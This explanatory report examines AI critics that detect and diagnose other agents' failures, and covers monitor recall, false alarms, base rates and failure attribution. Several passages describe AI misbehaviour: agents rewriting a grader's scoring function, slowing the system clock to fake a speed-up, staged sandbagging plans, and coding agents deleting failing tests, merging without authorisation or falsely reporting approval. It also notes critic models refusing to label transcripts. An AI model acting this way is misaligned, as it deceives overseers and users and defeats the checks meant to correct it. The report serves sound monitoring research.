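# AI agents that detect and debug one another's failures, and what this means for accountability

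## What it means for one AI agent to check another

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, works towards a goal by taking actions and reading their results. It can search documents, run code, send e-mail or move money, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory, reasons, plans, acts through a tool and stores the result. Several agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages form a multi-agent system, or team.

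An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. Traces matter because agents often fail silently. A conventional program may halt with an error message where it breaks, but an agent can carry on and deliver a wrong result in fluent prose. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) give the example of a bad decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. They add that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to the failure.

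Few organisations have the staff to read such records in bulk, so many use another AI model to do it. In this report, a "critic" is any AI model or agent that examines another agent's behaviour, whether its builders call it a judge, monitor, auditor or debugger. The agent it examines is the "subject agent".

### An overpaid refund

Take an invented online shop that runs a customer-service team of three agents. A customer writes that a €200 order came late and asks for compensation. The shop's current policy grants 10 per cent for late delivery. Last year's policy granted 25 per cent, and nobody has removed it from the document folder. The trace runs as follows:

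1. The policy agent searches the folder and gets back both policies.
2. The policy agent opens last year's policy.
3. The policy agent tells the calculation agent that late delivery earns a refund of 25 per cent.
4. The calculation agent works out €50 and passes the figure on.
5. The payment agent confirms that €50 is 25 per cent of €200, and pays.
6. The payment agent writes to the customer and closes the ticket.

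The shop owed €20 and paid €50. Nothing crashed, and the arithmetic was right. The payment agent checked the amount, but only against the figure it had received. Errors spread this way when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) documents a similar case, in which a sequence of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident number without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

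### Detecting, locating, explaining, correcting

A critic that reads the refund trace may have up to four jobs: detecting that the run failed, locating the fault, explaining it and correcting it. It may do one of these well and still fail at the next.

If the critic compares the payment with the current policy and finds €50 where there should be €20, it has detected the failure. It may still blame the calculation agent, which did its sum correctly, because the wrong amount first appears at step 4. Some critics don't have to detect failures. *CUADebug* (2026), which diagnoses agents that operate a computer through its screen, tells its critic at the outset that the run failed. It then asks separately for the step of the root error, a failure type, the evidence, a correction and a confidence score. The critic must answer even when the evidence is weak, so the fact that it names a step is not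 evidence that the run failed.

Now suppose the critic rightly names step 2 but explains that the policy agent misread the document. In fact the agent read an expired document accurately. The difference matters to the shop, since a better reader would not have helped and deleting the file would have. Measurements from *BenchTrace* (2026) suggest that explanations are harder to pin down than locations in at least some settings. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, independently marked failures in six kinds of task. On Jericho, a set of text adventure games, their locations matched with a score of 0.65 out of 1, where a match required the two marked stretches of the run to overlap by at least half. On the kind of failure their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck:

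$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.30 is only a rough comparison.

How well a critic corrects a run can differ from how well it handled the earlier stages. It might understand step 2 perfectly but propose only "search again", after which the policy agent opens the same outdated file, or it might misunderstand the cause entirely and still fix the run by changing the payment at step 5 to €20. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this in a simulated back office whose tasks include late-delivery refunds with an outdated policy among the documents. The study gave 13 AI models the traces of 62 failed runs and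 let each model replace a single action, after which the original agent continued alone. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87 per cent of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. The differences in repair between individual models were too small to establish a reliable ranking. The correlation across all 13 models between agreeing on the step and repairing the run is better evidence, and it was a modest 0.43.

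In one of their refund cases, corrections one step apart led to very different results. Nine of the critics rewrote an e-mail to the customer at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, though it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action there.

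Explaining a failure afterwards also differs from preventing it during the run. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the 62 failing runs by 45 percentage points when it was given the complete trace and told that the run had failed. When it monitored the same runs in progress, without being told how they would end, the gain was 31 points. There, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. Of the four models Canale and Soulis compared this way, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear gap between the two conditions.

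### Honest mistakes and misconduct

The policy agent in the example made an honest mistake. It would be cheating if the shop graded its agents with a program that looks for the line "policy checked" in each ticket, and the agent wrote that line without opening any policy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way its designers did not intend. Another form of misconduct is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

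METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled 10,919 agent transcripts, some of which show such behaviour. In one, an agent told to make a model-training script run faster presented the original, untrained model as the finished product. In another, an agent with about half its budget left gave up on a task that other models and humans had completed. METR cautions that giving up early is not necessarily sandbagging, because an agent may do so for benign reasons. The difference lies in the agent's aim, which its visible actions may not reveal.

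This changes what a critic needs to see. In METR's tests, access to the subject agent's reasoning was key to recognising sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which is usually visible in the code. The sandbagging result relies on staged examples, however, because METR looked for natural cases and found none. Its staff instead instructed a model to underperform, and they describe the resulting examples as often obvious. An agent that hides its intentions better could be much harder to catch, and METR thinks some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript.

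### A taxonomy of team failures

A critic needs a set of terms for faults in order to explain them. The most widely used set for teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They worked with six expert annotators to identify 14 failure modes, in three categories, from a close study of 150 traces. Annotators who applied the definitions independently agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers then used an AI annotator to extend the labelling to more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks for building agent teams.

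| Category | Failure modes | How it could look in the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The payment agent pays the same refund twice |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The policy agent finds two policies and does not ask which one applies |
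| Task verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly | The payment agent checks the sum and never checks the 25 per cent |

Verification failures made up a little under a quarter of the total. Many of the teams had an agent to check the work, but its checks were often superficial. In one case, the agents checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

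Later work points to verification more strongly. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the taxonomy to 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer infrastructure, and found that incorrect verification predicted failure better than any other mode. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for the same three models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones for Gemini-3-Flash, 83 and 43 per cent for Kimi-K2, and 94 and 50 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating steps, also on the MAST list, occurred in over 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs, often because the agent was checking whether a repair had taken effect. A critic that finds a MAST failure mode in a trace therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the run failed or,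 if it did, that this mode was the cause.

The taxonomy also reflects the teams it came from, whose agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private record and serve different parties, as would happen if the shop's payment agent belonged to an outside payments company. Three MAST modes (lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps) have no counterpart among these agents, but new modes appear, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

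### What counts as the right answer

To measure how good a critic is, researchers must compare its findings with some standard of truth. They use outcome tests, human labels and replay.

An outcome test is a program that decides from the final state whether the agent did the task correctly. Canale and Soulis use one that compares refunds to the cent and looks for the required e-mails. In the invented shop, such a test would find €50 where €20 should be, which would show that the run failed but not where. An outcome test can also pass a faulty run. If both policies had granted 10 per cent, the policy agent's carelessness would not have affected the final state. Many tasks also have no single correct result. Huo and colleagues note that the same request may have several equally acceptable answers, so a test must allow for legitimate variation and still catch real errors.

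Human labels can cover more, because a person can read the trace and say which step was wrong and why. *POIROT* (2026) calls human evaluation the gold standard for debugging agent teams, but also costly and variable from one rater to the next. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for values that agents had made up, and their kappa was only 0.40. Agreement about reasoning was weaker still in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), where two AI judges labelled 360 runs. They agreed in 80 per cent of cases on whether wrong reasoning had driven the decision, but their kappa was only 0.17 because, by the formula above, chance alone would have produced about 76 per cent agreement. In the refund case, one labeller might choose step 2, where the policy agent opened the wrong file, and another step 5, where the payment agent could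 have stopped the payment. If the official label is step 2, a critic that names step 5 scores zero, even if its correction would have worked.

Replay avoids that dispute. The experimenter restores the run to an earlier state, changes something and lets the agent continue. If the run now succeeds, the change was a good repair. This requires an environment that the experimenter can restore exactly, so it works for a simulated shop but not for a real bank transfer. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single success proves little. For this reason, Canale and Soulis run five continuations for each change. Replay also does not always identify a single cause. In the refund run, either opening the current policy at step 2 or correcting the amount at step 4 would repair the failure.

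Once there is a standard, three numbers describe how well a critic detects failures. Recall is the share of faulty runs that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty. When Canale and Soulis had critics watch 87 runs live, GPT-6 Luna intervened in all 62 that were heading for failure and in 8 of the 25 that were heading for success. Counting each intervention as a flag, its recall was 100 per cent, its false-alarm rate 32 per cent and its precision 89 per cent (62 of 70). Its precision was high partly because the base rate, the share of all runs that were faulty, was 71 per cent. The same critic would have lower precision if the base rate were lower.

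The same measures apply to labels within a run. MAST's AI annotator had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.83 against the human experts. It missed nearly a quarter of the failure modes the experts marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong by their standard.

### Which step caused it, and who must answer for it

The word "responsible" appears often in writing on agent failures. Huo and colleagues ask which step to hold responsible for a failure, and Qi and colleagues write about finding the responsible agent. Both use the word to describe what caused the failure. Step 2 is responsible for the overpayment in this sense, because the shop would have paid €20 if the policy agent had opened the current policy.

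Accountability, by contrast, is a relation in which a person or organisation must explain its conduct to others, who can question it and impose consequences. The shop, as the deployer (the organisation that put the agents to use), and the developer (the organisation that built them) can both be accountable in this sense, but a step in a trace cannot. Which of them must answer for the lost €30 depends on what each had committed to do, knew and could have prevented, and the trace may not record any of this. Even if a critic identified step 2, explained it correctly and repaired the run, the shop would still have to find out whether deleting the old policy was anybody's job.

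## Detecting that a run has gone wrong

Somebody has to notice the overpayment before the online shop can ask whose job it was to delete the old policy. If there is a test for the outcome, a program can detect the error. Otherwise, a critic has to read the trace and decide whether the run looks faulty, and it may miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

### From a trace to a flag

The procedure that METR applied to its transcripts has four steps:

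1. The critic receives a written description of the behaviour to look for, such as reward hacking.
2. Software cuts the trace into chunks that the critic can read one at a time. It repeats the first five messages with every chunk, so that the critic always has the task in view.
3. The critic returns a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it.
4. Software compares the score with a threshold and flags the run if the score is high enough.

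The critic supplies only the score. People choose the threshold, and their choice decides how many faults slip through and how many false alarms somebody has to read. Suppose the shop has 1,100 finished runs, and its staff already know that 100 of them are faulty and 1,000 are sound. An invented critic scores them all, and the shop tries four thresholds:

| Flag a run if it scores at least | Faulty runs flagged (of 100) | Sound runs flagged (of 1,000) | Precision |
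|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 7 | 85 | 50 | 63% |
| 4 | 96 | 200 | 32% |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 17% |

The critic is the same in every row, but lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 catches 11 more faulty runs and adds 150 false alarms. A shop that loses €30 on each missed fault might choose a threshold of 9, while a bank whose agents move large sums might choose 4 and hire more reviewers.

Recall alone is a poor measure of a critic, because a critic that flags everything has perfect recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing examples of misbehaviour with harmless ones, 3,010 samples in all, and reporting both the share of misbehaviour missed and the false-alarm rate. Another solution is to compare recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. METR set its rate at 5 per cent because that produced roughly as many false alarms as its staff could read during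 an evaluation.

A further measure describes the scores without fixing any threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{faulty}} > S_{\text{sound}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{faulty}} = S_{\text{sound}})$$

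Here $S$ is the critic's score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. METR's best critics reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

Even a critic with a high AUROC may leave its users little choice of threshold. METR found that its critics seldom gave scores between the extremes. If nearly every run gets a 0 or a 10, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 barely changes which runs are flagged, so an organisation cannot use it to reduce false alarms slightly. GPT-5 spread its scores better than the other critics did.

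Worse, long traces can lead critics to rate harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found this with standard critics once the material exceeded 30,000 tokens, in a test on artificially modified records of an agent making bank transfers. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the malicious runs will also flag the harmless ones. The experiment covers a single task, but 30,000 tokens is not long for an agent, given that Huo and colleagues put the traces of long tasks above 100,000. Splitting the trace into chunks limits how much the critic reads at once, but it can separate a bad decision at step 7 from its visible effect at step 50.

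### Results on transcripts with human labels

Researchers need runs with known faults to measure recall. The METR transcripts, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), provide them. They come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 runs and found 1,014 sound and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR reports its critics' results only on the reviewed runs because it estimates that about 6 per cent of the unreviewed runs are mislabelled.

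In October 2025, METR's best critics caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, prompted by how heavily METR had relied on AI analysts to investigate a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face. They used two of METR's original critics, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest critics caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures of 98 per cent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging.

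GPT-5 had also been METR's best critic, so a newer model cannot explain the rise from 87 to 98 per cent. The small sample may explain part of it. MALT contains only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so each missed run lowers recall by about one percentage point, and METR describes its own estimates as noisy. On sandbagging, where the sample is far larger, the figure hardly changed.

Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solves a programming-contest problem in Rust. It noticed that its code and the grading program shared a software library, and it rewrote the scoring function so every submission would pass. It spelled out the plan in its reasoning, and every critic in Hall and Thompson's tests flagged the run.

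Critic models have missed some tricky cases of reward hacking, and METR records one miss that was obvious. An agent asked to make a piece of code run faster instead replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed, so that any program would appear a thousand times faster to the grader. A comment in the agent's code described this as a performance trick that would reduce the time the scorer measured. The critic, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, saying that the agent had made valid improvements and had not tampered with any timers. A reviewer who read only that explanation would have found it specific and reassuring. Using other methods, METR also found a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its critics had failed to flag.

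True recall could be lower than the figures measured on MALT. METR found the dataset's natural examples through unusual scores, keyword searches, automated classification and human reading. Cheating that all of these methods missed is not labelled as cheating in the dataset, so a monitor's failure to detect it does not lower its measured recall.

The evidence on sandbagging is weaker still, because almost all of it comes from METR's 1,505 staged runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played the sandbagger, often mentioned its instructions in its reasoning, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning until the intention appeared to be the agent's own. In one edited example, the agent plans to act confused, make some reasoning errors and submit a formula it knows does not fit the data. A critic that can read such a plan can easily detect the sandbagging. If the agent never wrote the plan down, the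 critic would see only a wrong formula, which an honest but weaker model would also produce.

METR had a model make the recorded reasoning harder to read by rewriting it in shorter, vaguer, multilingual or rambling form. The critics did about as well as before, which suggests that a critic can handle unclear reasoning as long as the intention is still somewhere in it.

Hall and Thompson also tried two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, as critics, and both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions would probably have prevented the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the two studies would remain comparable. Anyone who runs a critic automatically needs a separate category for refusals, because software that looks only for high scores will treat an unlabeled run as sound.

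A critic that reads one run at a time cannot detect some faults. Stein, Brown and colleagues give misuse campaigns and covert sabotage as examples in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, because each run may look harmless and only the pattern across many runs reveals the problem. METR takes a similar view of sandbagging, which may show up only when somebody compares an agent's performance across tasks. In the refund case, one payment of €50 might look like a goodwill gesture, but forty payments at exactly 25 per cent would point to the old policy.

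Hall and Thompson added a second collection of transcripts, which covers risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Overall, they conclude that AI critics are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Accounting for the base rate of misbehaviour shows why both can be true.

### Why most flags can be false

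Suppose an organisation has 100,000 runs to check and a critic with a recall of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about the best result on reward hacking. If 2 per cent of the runs are faulty, there are 2,000 faulty runs, and the critic flags 1,960 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 98,000 sound runs, which makes 4,900 false alarms. Of the 6,860 flags, only 29 per cent are correct. In general,

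$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the base rate. The same critic gives very different precision at different base rates:

| Base rate | Faulty runs in 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

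The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the runs are sound in every case, but the number of real faults shrinks. A test collection with a lot of misbehaviour can therefore make a critic look more reliable than it will be in use. METR warns that the proportions in MALT reflect how it gathered the runs and are not a useful guide to how often agents misbehave.

In Canale and Soulis's simulated back office, 89 per cent of the runs that the GPT-6 Luna critic flagged were faulty. If only 2 per cent of all runs were faulty and the critic's error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 6 per cent.

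A flag is still informative. Written in odds, the effect of a flag is

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{flag})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{\alpha}$$

and with these figures $r/\alpha$ is 19.6. A flag multiplies the odds that a run is faulty by almost twenty. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, a person reading runs at random would have to read about 1,000 to find a faulty one, while a person reading only flagged runs would have to read about 52. That is a large saving for a team that was going to read transcripts anyway. For anyone who planned to act on each flag automatically, by suspending the agent or reporting a customer, the same critic would be wrong 98 times in 100.

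Better recall would hardly reduce the share of flags that are false. At the 2 per cent base rate, raising recall from 98 to 100 per cent adds only 40 true flags per 100,000 runs, which still produce 4,900 false ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of all flags to be correct, it has to fall to about the base rate, whether that is 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. One way to lower it is to raise the threshold for flagging a run, but that also lowers recall. METR concluded that there was still much room for improvement where users can tolerate only very few false alarms.

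Another way is to send every flagged run to a second critic. If that critic had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 1,921 of the 1,960 true flags and only 245 of the 4,900 false ones, and precision would rise from 29 to 89 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a second language model may well flag the same harmless runs as the first.

When agents misbehave less often, each flag is less likely to be correct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If an organisation switches to such models but keeps its old critic and threshold, the number of false alarms will stay about the same while the number of real cases falls. Reviewers will then find that more of the flags they check are false,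 and may stop taking them seriously.

### Measuring how common a fault is

The false alarms that spoil individual verdicts do much less harm to an estimate of the total, because their number is predictable. The share of all runs that a critic flags, $f$, consists of true flags and false ones:

$$f = r\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-\alpha}{r-\alpha}$$

which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. In the example, the critic flags 6,860 of 100,000 runs, so $f$ is 0.0686, and

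$$\pi = \frac{0.0686-0.05}{0.98-0.05} = 0.02$$

The organisation has recovered the true rate of 2 per cent from a set of flags that were mostly wrong, but it still cannot tell which 1,960 of the 6,860 flagged runs are faulty. Calculating the total requires only the number of false alarms to subtract. The formula cannot show whether a particular flag is a false alarm, which the organisation would need to know to judge a single case.

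With 100,000 runs, chance variation in the number of flags adds an uncertainty of less than 0.2 percentage points either way. Mistakes about the critic's error rates are a bigger worry. Suppose the critic's real false-alarm rate on these runs is 6 per cent, but the organisation assumes 5. The critic will flag 7.84 per cent of the runs, and the formula will give a base rate of 3.1 per cent instead of 2. If the real false-alarm rate is 4 per cent, the estimate falls below 1 per cent. A mistake about recall has less effect. If recall is really 88 per cent instead of 98, the estimate falls only from 2 to 1.8 per cent.

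MALT has 1,014 reviewed sound runs, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent measured on that many runs has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way. With that margin in the formula, an estimated prevalence of 2 per cent could mean a true figure anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. The method fails for a fault that occurs in one run in a thousand, and can even return a negative number. Hall and Thompson's optimism about measuring prevalence is therefore justified for fairly common faults and for critics whose false-alarm rate has been measured on many sound runs. Those runs should also resemble the ones under examination, because a rate measured on METR's software tasks may not apply to agents that handle a shop's refunds.

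Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. If a critic's error rates stay constant between two months, the change in the base rate is simply

$$\pi_2 - \pi_1 = \frac{f_2 - f_1}{r-\alpha}$$

and an error in the assumed false-alarm rate almost cancels out. If the share of flagged runs falls from 6.86 to 5.93 per cent, the base rate has fallen by one percentage point. The assumption of constant error rates is least safe when the organisation replaces its agents with a new model, since the new agents may write traces that the critic reads differently.

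*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often an AI critic flagged coding agents' behaviour in actual use. The research organisation Transluce had the critic examine about 8,600 sessions in which people worked with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The critic looked for "overselling", where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens a check on its work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test it had not managed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. In others, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

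| Severe cases, as share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

These rates are lower than the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that METR accepted, which is possible only because Transluce built its critic to avoid false alarms on severe cases. An AI model drafted detailed marking instructions from a short description and examples, and Transluce's staff rewrote them by hand. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the staff then tried the instructions on 100 random runs, read the cases that the critic called severe, and compared its results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. After several rounds, they added a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check every severe flag sceptically.

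The low flag rates in Transluce's own sessions limit how high the critic's false-alarm rate could be. If it flags 0.1 per cent of sessions, false flags included, its false-alarm rate there cannot be much above 0.1 per cent. The rate may not be as low on SWE-chat, because the users and projects differ. But the critic flagged monitor evasion in only 1.9 per cent of sessions there, or about 95, few enough for people to read every one.

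Missed cases are harder to rule out. If the critic caught only half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 3.8 per cent. The gap between the two collections also shows that coding agents have no single base rate that an organisation could insert into the formula. The data cannot be used to determine which model behaves best, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

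### AI review of code

The most widely used critics examine computer code. Programmers usually change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others review before they are added. AI reviewers now read many of these requests and comment on particular lines. Each comment works like a flag, but it also gives a location and often proposes a correction. The reviewer mostly judges the finished code and may never see the trace of the agent that wrote it.

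In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. To get examples with known answers, they paid people to insert bugs into the code and describe them. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. When the team made the model search more exhaustively, it reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones, as happens when a detection threshold is lowered.

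Since then AI review has become routine in many open-source projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI agents opened 56 per cent of them. That share is not typical of GitHub, because the researchers chose only projects in which AI agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests.

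Only 928 of those conversations involved an AI agent reviewing code that an agent had submitted, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing its own work. The real total is probably higher, because Zhong and colleagues identified the author by the account that opened the pull request, so code that an AI wrote and a person submitted was counted as human-written.

Pull requests that agents submit under their own names give a clearer view of AI checking AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 of them in popular projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, although a person may have read the code without commenting. On the rest, agents wrote 72 per cent of the 39,122 review comments. When agents write both the code and most of the review comments, the quality of those comments matters a great deal.

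One test of a review comment's quality is whether programmers act on it, but the results depend heavily on what counts as acting. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, in 341 projects, and found that people or agents had marked 71 per cent of them as resolved. Zhong and colleagues looked instead at code that reviewers proposed, and found that programmers adopted 16.6 per cent of the AI suggestions and 56.5 per cent of the human ones.

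The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. Anyone with the right permissions on GitHub can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so 71 per cent is a generous measure. Adoption is a strict one, because it can miss cases where a programmer agrees that a problem exists but fixes it differently. The comparison between AI and human reviewers is more informative because Zhong and colleagues applied the same standard to both, though not on the same code.

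A comment that programmers ignore is not necessarily a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues found 15,652 unresolved comments, of which only 1,056 had any reply. In the 470 of these discussions that they read closely, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong and that the programmers had designed the code that way on purpose. When the design was deliberate, the reviewer may have described the code accurately and lacked only the reason for it, much as a critic of the refund team might flag a discount without knowing that the manager had approved it by telephone. Nobody wrote down a reason for the great majority of unresolved comments, so the data cannot show what share were false alarms.

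Acceptance also depends on convenience. Including ready-made code was the strongest predictor that a comment would be resolved, and long or complicated comments were resolved less often. A trivial one-click correction may therefore look more successful in these statistics than a warning about a serious flaw that would take a day to fix. When programmers adopted AI suggestions, the code also grew significantly more in size and complexity than when they adopted human ones.

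None of these figures measures recall, the share of existing bugs that the reviewer finds. Programmers can accept or reject only the comments the reviewer makes, so the bugs it overlooked aren't counted, and nobody knows how many bugs the 300 projects contain. To measure recall, researchers need material with known errors, as OpenAI had when it paid people to insert bugs.

In a neighbouring field, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models, about eighteen months before the study, found around 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent in a test with single errors. The lowest cost of reaching 50 per cent recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. The study measured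 precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so it gives no precision figure for Codex 5.6 Sol. By the arithmetic above, most of a checker's findings could still be false at 99 per cent recall if errors are rare and the checker objects too readily.

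## Identifying the agent and the step at fault

Once a critic has flagged the refund run, the shop still has to find out which of its three agents to change, and where. Researchers call this task failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step that caused a failure. People can do it by reading the trace, but it is slow. In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators finding the causes of 170 failed runs by hand took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, and 62.5 hours in total.

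### The decisive step

Most work on failure attribution uses a definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a standard set of test cases) made up of failed agent runs. Let $\tau$ be the trace of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep all earlier steps as they were, and let the team continue from there. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. The decisive step is

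$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

The step $t^{*}$ is the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. The agent that acted at that step is at fault.

In the refund run, any one of four corrections would have led to a refund of €20. The policy agent could have opened the current policy at step 2 or reported 10 per cent at step 3, the calculation agent could have worked out €20 at step 4, or the payment agent could have paid €20 at step 5. Step 2 is the earliest of these, so it is the decisive step, and the policy agent is at fault. Step 1 does not count because the search correctly returned both policies. Someone might object that a good search would have left out expired documents, which would make step 1 decisive. The formula can't settle that dispute because it assumes that the correct action at each step is already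 known.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention too. It suits a shop that wants to stop this error at its source, but a shop trying to prevent any wrong payment might care more about step 5, where one good check would catch bad figures from any agent.

Some failures have no decisive step, because no single correction would make the run succeed. Suppose the payment agent had also failed to send the customer a required e-mail. Correcting step 2 would fix the amount, but the run would still fail unless the agent also sent the e-mail.

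Runs with several errors are common. *TRAIL* (2025) avoids having to pick one by labelling every error in a trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that TRAIL contains 841 errors in 148 traces, each labelled with a location, a category, supporting evidence and a level of impact. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found more than one labelled location in 81 per cent of the 143 traces they examined. Some of these errors may follow from earlier ones, so a trace with several labels can still have a single decisive step.

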